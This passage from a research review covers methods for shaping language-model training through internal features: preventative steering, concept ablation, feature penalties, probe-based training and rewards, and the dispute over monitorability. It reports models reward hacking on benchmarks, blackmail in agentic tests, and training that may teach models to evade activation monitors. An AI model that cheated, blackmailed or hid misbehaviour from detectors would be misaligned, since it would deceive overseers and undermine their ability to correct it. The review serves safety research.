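3. Fine-tune the model on data that might instil the trait, adding ε·v to the activation at one layer for every token.
4. Stop adding the vector once training is over.

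This works, roughly, because the vector supplies what the weights would otherwise have to learn. Suppose the model fits a set of malicious answers best when its total reading along v is 2. The model's own reading, a, starts at 0 and the vector adds ε, so the loss is (a + ε − 2)². Without the vector, training raises a to 2 and the model becomes malicious. With ε = 2, the loss is already zero, so a stays at 0. With ε = 3, training lowers a to −1, where it stays after the developer removes the vector.

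Grant and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B when they fine-tuned it on "evil" answers. At the start of ordinary training, the gradient pushed the activations towards the evil direction, but with the vector added at a strength of 2, it pushed them away. After training without the vector, the model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil. The score fell to 63.3 with a strength of 1, 33.3 with 2 and 2.8 with 9. A random vector of the same length barely lowered the score, so the direction mattered.

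The protection also blocked harmless learning. After training on evil answers rewritten in capital letters, an unprotected model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, while a model trained with a protection strength of 2 wrote only 50.8% that way. Stronger settings prevented nearly all of the evil but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

In another experiment, the team left the activations alone and changed the gradient along the evil direction during one pass through the data. Forcing it to point away from evil cut the score from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it towards evil while the model trained on harmless data raised the score from 0 to 97.7, but also made the model's answers much less coherent. This is strong evidence that the direction can control what the model learns. But when the team deleted that part of the gradient, the model still scored 89.6, so it didn't need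 a gradient along the evil direction to learn the trait.

### Side effects on refusals

Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering partly because it preserves general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked whether the method also preserves refusals. They fine-tuned three models on hallucinated answers, with and without the hallucination vector, and measured how often each model gave harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

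| Model | Harmful answers, no vector | Harmful answers, strongest vector | Hallucination score, strongest vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination, its supposed target. Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers seems to have damaged the models' refusals, and the vector may mostly have prevented that damage. This side effect is welcome, but a developer who measured only hallucination, fluency and general knowledge would have missed it.

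The sycophancy vector had smaller effects on refusals, and their direction differed between benchmarks. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while answers to the unsafe prompts in XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so these small differences may be noise. The large drops in the table are less likely to be noise, because they appeared in all three models.

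### Removing the concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does nearly the opposite of preventative steering. It removes the unwanted concept from the activations throughout training, so the model has to fit the examples without it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) gives the operation at each chosen layer as

h ← h − Q·Qᵀ·h

where the columns of Q are directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, that span the concept. With a single direction, this is ordinary ablation to zero. Later layers cannot use anything written along that direction, so writing there does nothing to reduce the error, and the gradient that passes back through the layer has no component along it.

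To find the directions, the developer fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and compares its activations before and after. A person or another model then reads the texts that most activate each main direction of change, or each SAE feature that changed, to decide which directions or features are undesirable. But ordinary fine-tuning teaches wanted and unwanted things together. *Inoculation Adapters* points out that some of the main directions would therefore express the skill the developer wants. It avoids this by comparing the original model with one that has an add-on trained to isolate the unwanted trait.

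The evil experiment gives some reason to doubt that removing a single direction would be enough. However, Grant and colleagues deleted only the gradient along their direction, so the model could still use the direction while processing text. Concept ablation also prevents this use, and can remove several directions at once.

### Penalising features that cause misalignment

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (*BLOCK-EM*, 2026) apply a penalty like k·p(h) to features that have passed a causal test. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned, much as bad advice had done to GPT-4o in OpenAI's persona experiments. They then looked for SAE features that increased misalignment in the original model when steered one way and reduced it in the misaligned model when steered the other way. This test is stricter than checking only whether a feature can induce the behaviour.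 They kept 20 features and fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on those features.

For a feature that promotes misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's current value and z₀ is its value in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. If z₀ is 2, a value of 5 costs 9 and a value of 1 costs nothing. The penalty therefore leaves the feature free to do whatever it did before, and only stops training from strengthening it.

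Ordinary fine-tuning made 40% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned. A moderate penalty lowered that to 21%, and a very strong one lowered it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. With the layers after the penalised one frozen, the penalty cut misalignment from 38% to 3% and added almost no incoherence. Penalising the same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad advice and for insecure code. Averaged over six subjects, one setting cut misalignment by 93% and left the model about 4% worse at its assigned task, which was to give bad advice on that one subject.

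Causal testing improved the choice of target here. Penalising random features, or those whose activity had changed most, gave partial protection or none.

But the protection wore off. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. They considered three explanations:

- *The features had changed their meaning.* The SAE still reconstructed the model's activations well, which the researchers take as evidence against this. It is fairly weak evidence, because an SAE could reconstruct activations accurately even if the model had begun to use some of the features differently.
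- *Later layers had found a way around the penalty.* Misalignment returned even when those layers were frozen, so they weren't necessary for it.
- *The model was using other directions at the same layer.* Replacing that layer's activations with the original model's, as the misaligned model wrote each token, eliminated the misalignment. A new search also found further features there that could control it.

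The third explanation fits best, and it matches the move from f1 to f2 in the invented example. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower during long training. A developer may therefore have to repeat the causal search as the model trains, and cannot know in advance how many times.

### Keeping the detector up to date

A developer can refit the detector automatically instead of searching for new features by hand. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared frozen and refitted probes on two models that readily answered harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and an early Mistral model without safety training. The probes read activations as the models generated text and applied a penalty for harmful content. A second penalty kept the models close to their original behaviour on ordinary requests.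 The training included no examples of good replies to harmful requests.

The penalty fell to zero when the probes were frozen, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Refitting the probes after every update made harmful answers much less common and kept general abilities close to their original level. Each refit used the same labelled texts but ran them through the changed model, so the probes could follow the concept as its representation shifted.

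A probe can penalise a bad answer without specifying what a good one would be. The improved models almost never refused. When asked for bomb-making instructions, one said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other replies were garbled, particularly from Mistral.

The results for honesty were clearer. Under pressure to lie, Qwen3-14B stayed consistent with its own stated beliefs on 47% of test questions before training, 63% after training with one linear probe and 75% after training with several. The trained model kept its general abilities and still wrote coherent answers, which often challenged a false premise in the question.

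### Rewards from features

Penalties like these send a gradient directly through the detector into the model's activations, which gives the optimiser exact information about how to change them. Reinforcement learning gives the optimiser less information. The model writes several answers, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used this approach to reduce hallucination in Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first labelled factual claims as supported or hallucinated and graded attempts to fix the hallucinated ones. The team trained probes to predict these labels and grades from Gemma's activations. During Gemma's training, one set of probes flagged doubtful claims in its writing. Gemma then maintained, retracted or corrected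 each claim, and a second set of probes scored the retractions and corrections.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations, but most of that did not come from a change in Gemma's ordinary writing:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinated less by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in the text made later claims more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolved the flagged claims | 13 |

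A developer who used the trained model without the probes would get only the first 10 points. But those 10 points seem to be a real improvement. The model made about as many factual claims as before (63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6), so it hadn't just become vague.

Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which processed the trained model's text. Training could not make the probes less accurate by rearranging the trained model's activations, because the probes never read them. It could do so only by changing the text. This probably explains why a fixed detector worked here but failed in the experiments on harmful answers, although the studies also differ in the behaviour and the training method. The trained model could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy. The team found no sign of this, but accepts that more training might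 produce it.

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes another reward based on internal signals. Its scoring network was also frozen so that the reward stayed the same while the models changed, but the developer has to check separately that a frozen reward still measures the right thing.

### The dispute over monitoring

Many researchers think developers should not train on these signals at all, because training against a detector may produce a model that still misbehaves in ways the detector no longer picks up. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "the most forbidden technique" in March 2025. Such an outcome would be worse than doing nothing, since the developer would no longer be warned of the misbehaviour and would be falsely confident in the model.

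Suppose, for illustration, that a detector stays silent on 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. Silence then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 95/10, or 9.5. If training has pushed the detector's reading to zero whether or not the behaviour is gone, the detector is silent on every model. The multiplier is then 1, so the developer can no longer learn anything from the detector.

The loss would be more serious now than a few years ago. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore considers it more urgent to monitor activations directly. If a developer damages this monitoring too, there may be no good substitute.

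Supporters reply that training against one detector need not destroy the information that other detectors could use. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trained models against probes that were refitted during training, then fitted entirely new linear probes to the changed models. The new probes' AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. New probes could still detect harmfulness even in models where training had made frozen probes useless.

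This is good evidence against an absolute ban, but it does not fully answer the objection. The new probes were trained on labelled examples of harmful and dishonest text, which a developer would not have for a behaviour nobody has noticed. The tests also measured whether a model's activations distinguish harmful from harmless text that the researchers supplied, which is not quite the same as revealing the model's own misbehaviour in an unfamiliar situation. In earlier work that the paper reviews, training on detectors sometimes produced evasion instead of better behaviour, depending on the detector's quality, the training algorithm and the limits on how far the model may change.

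A developer can reduce the risk by keeping some detectors out of training and using them for checks only. These should differ from the training detector in more than their random starting point, because similar detectors are likely to fail together. But if a held-out detector gives a warning and the developer keeps adjusting the training until the warning stops, that detector has become part of the training process too.

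Another option is to use the detector to find and fix problems in the training setup. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open-weight models cheated in 50–96% of their attempts at agent benchmarks. It also reports that probes on the models' activations caught cases that a monitor reading their written reasoning missed. Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause a run in progress, and to find impossible tasks and faulty tests that reward cheating. If a developer repairs a faulty test, cheating on it no longer earns reward, whether or not the probe would have caught it, so training is much less likely to hide the signal.

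The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued in February 2026 that it is reasonable to research training on model internals. Researching the technique is easier to defend than using it on a model people will rely on. In an experiment, researchers already know which behaviour to look for and can measure it without the detector, so they will notice if the detector fails. Using the technique in a released model is hardest to justify when the detector is the only way to find the behaviour.

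### Training without an internal feature

Steering towards "desperate" made blackmail more common, but Anthropic has reduced blackmail without targeting any feature. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, changed the training examples instead. They concluded that blackmail and similar misconduct arose mainly because earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas the tests gave the model tools and let it act alone.

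Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that resembled the tests and in which the model behaved well reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Misconduct fell to about 3% when the examples also included thoughtful reasoning about ethics, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

In another set of examples, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on about 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on a broad automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the team left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

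In other experiments, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The best mixture reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, unlike those of the penalty on misalignment features. However, the later training in Anthropic's experiment was meant to make the model safer and didn't reward misconduct.

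Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like scenarios can improve test results without making the model much safer in general, and so make misalignment harder to detect. Critics raise the same objection to training on detectors, and Goodhart's law applies to both. The advice examples avoided this problem because they were so unlike the tests that the tests remained informative.

Not all document training generalises this well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that models trained on documents about aligned AI and models trained on documents about misaligned AI performed much the same on realistic chat and agent tests. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had more success with documents that discuss a model's intended behaviour. They found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values depending on which documents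 they had been trained on beforehand. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Feature-based methods therefore have to beat a baseline that is strong in some experiments and unreliable in others.

### What knowing the feature added

The closest comparison is between preventative steering and inoculation prompting, which requires no access to the model's internals. The developer adds an instruction such as a request to be evil to the training examples, then leaves it out when the model is in use. The instruction plays much the same role as the vector. Grant and colleagues compared the two at strengths chosen, where possible, to do similar damage to harmless learning. These are the trait scores after training, out of 100:

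| Trait and model | Inoculation prompting | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|
| Evil, Qwen2.5 7B | 31.6 | 33.3 |
| Evil, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 55.8 |
| Hallucination, Qwen3 4B | 56.3 | 98.5 |

The prompt prevented a new trait as well as the vector did, or much better. But the vector worked better when the model was already evil. During further training on evil data, steering with the vector lowered the score by 61.0 points compared with unprotected training, while the varied prompts lowered it by only 0.7. A single fixed prompt did somewhat better than the varied prompts but still removed far less of the existing trait than steering did.

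Other comparisons favour the internal methods more clearly. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty balanced safety and task performance better than inoculation prompting, preventative steering or a general penalty on changing the model's outputs. Training with refitted probes did better than direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, when there were few pairs. With 5,000 pairs, the two were about equal. For Prasad and colleagues, the main benefit was lower cost. Scoring 300 steps of training cost about $3,800 with probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

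Knowing which feature causes a trait helps most when good training examples are scarce, when checking answers takes a lot of work, or when the model already has the trait. It helps less when a developer can write better examples. Anthropic has a direction that affects blackmail and a training method that reduces blackmail without using that direction, but nobody has yet compared training with and without it.
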